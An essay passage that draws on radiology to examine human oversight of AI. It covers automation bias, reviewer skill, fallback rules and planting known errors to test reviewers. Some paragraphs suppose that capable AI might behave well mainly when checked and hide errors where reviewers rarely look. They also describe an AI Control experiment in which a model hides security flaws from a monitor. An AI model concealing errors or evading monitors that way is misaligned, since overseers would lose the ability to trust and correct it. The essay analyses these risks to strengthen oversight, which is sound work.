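Knowable Magazine calls radiology a bellwether for expert decision-making systems across healthcare "and perhaps in other fields". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites medical diagnosis when it discusses automation bias in AI generally. The "perhaps" is a reasonable caution, because radiology has several advantages that other fields may lack.

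Most radiology programs do one narrow task. A radiologist who works with software that detects brain bleeds soon learns that it confuses calcium with blood, and can watch for it. A general system that runs a company's purchasing could misread a contract, pay a fraudster or break a sanctions law, and a reviewer who is good at spotting one of these errors may be bad at spotting another, so a single value of *d* would mean very little. Drafted reports already move radiology in this direction, since a draft can be wrong about anything in the image.

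Radiologists also eventually learn from a biopsy or a later scan whether many of their decisions were right. If an AI advises a company to close a factory, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so nobody can calculate how often such advice is wrong. Radiology's advantage is only partial, because a woman doesn't get a biopsy if the radiologist dismisses the AI's flag on her mammogram. And some general tasks are easier to check than a mammogram. A programmer can run new code against hundreds of tests in minutes, while an interval cancer may take two years to appear.

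The reviewer's own ability also matters. A radiologist can read the scan without help. But if an AI becomes much better than any available reviewer, the reviewer will correct fewer of its errors and wrongly overrule more of its correct answers. The results collected by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the combination will then do worse than the AI alone. There may still be good reasons to keep the reviewer, who may know something the AI doesn't, or society may want a person who can refuse. Policymakers who rely on these reasons should say that they are keeping the reviewer for something other than accuracy.

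The largest difference is that radiology software has no aims of its own. A program that misses a tumour isn't hiding it, and it behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. More capable systems might pursue goals that their developers did not intend, and might behave well mainly when they expect someone to check. If so, their errors would be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look, and a *d* measured on ordinary errors would be far too optimistic.

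In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment around the possibility that a strong model might hide security flaws in the code it wrote. A weaker, trusted model picked out the most suspicious code for a small amount of human review. They assumed that the human reviewers would recognise any such flaw in code they inspected. The experiments on planted errors in radiology reports cast doubt on that assumption, even though those errors were not designed to escape notice.

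### Overseeing the system as well as the case

Radiology has extended oversight beyond the individual case, and this may be the practice that transfers best to more capable AI. Vara's combination of a threshold, monitoring and a fallback rule is the clearest example. A company could similarly let an AI approve customer refunds below $50, check a random sample of them, and require a person to approve every refund if the error rate in the sample doubled.

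Software can also do some of the checking. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a program that compares an X-ray with the finished report and looks for omissions. It led to the discovery of relevant missed findings in about 25 of 25,104 X-rays (0.1%). The radiologist reads the X-ray without seeing the AI's opinion, so it can't sway her, and she looks again only when there is a possible problem. This arrangement does not offer the time savings that make drafts attractive.

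Overseers still need to look at individual cases. An AI that makes one disastrous decision in 100,000 would be as hard to catch from totals as a few extra missed cancers at a screening site. Waiting for errors to show up in the totals is tolerable when each one affects a single patient, but much less so when one error could shut down a power grid.

Fallback rules also depend on having enough people to take over, as in breast screening, and on those people still being able to do the job. Flight 447 shows what can happen when pilots are out of practice. An organisation that counts on a fallback should pay to keep it usable, for instance by having staff do some of the work without AI every week.

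A hospital could also test its reviewers the way airports test security staff, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary luggage. It could plant a known error in one draft in 200 and record whether the radiologist corrects it, provided that the software intercepts any error she misses before the report goes out. This would give the hospital its own estimate of *d* under normal working conditions, and the planted errors might help keep radiologists alert. If a system might conceal its mistakes, the people testing its reviewers would have to plant errors that are as well hidden as the system's own, and they might not be clever enough to do that.
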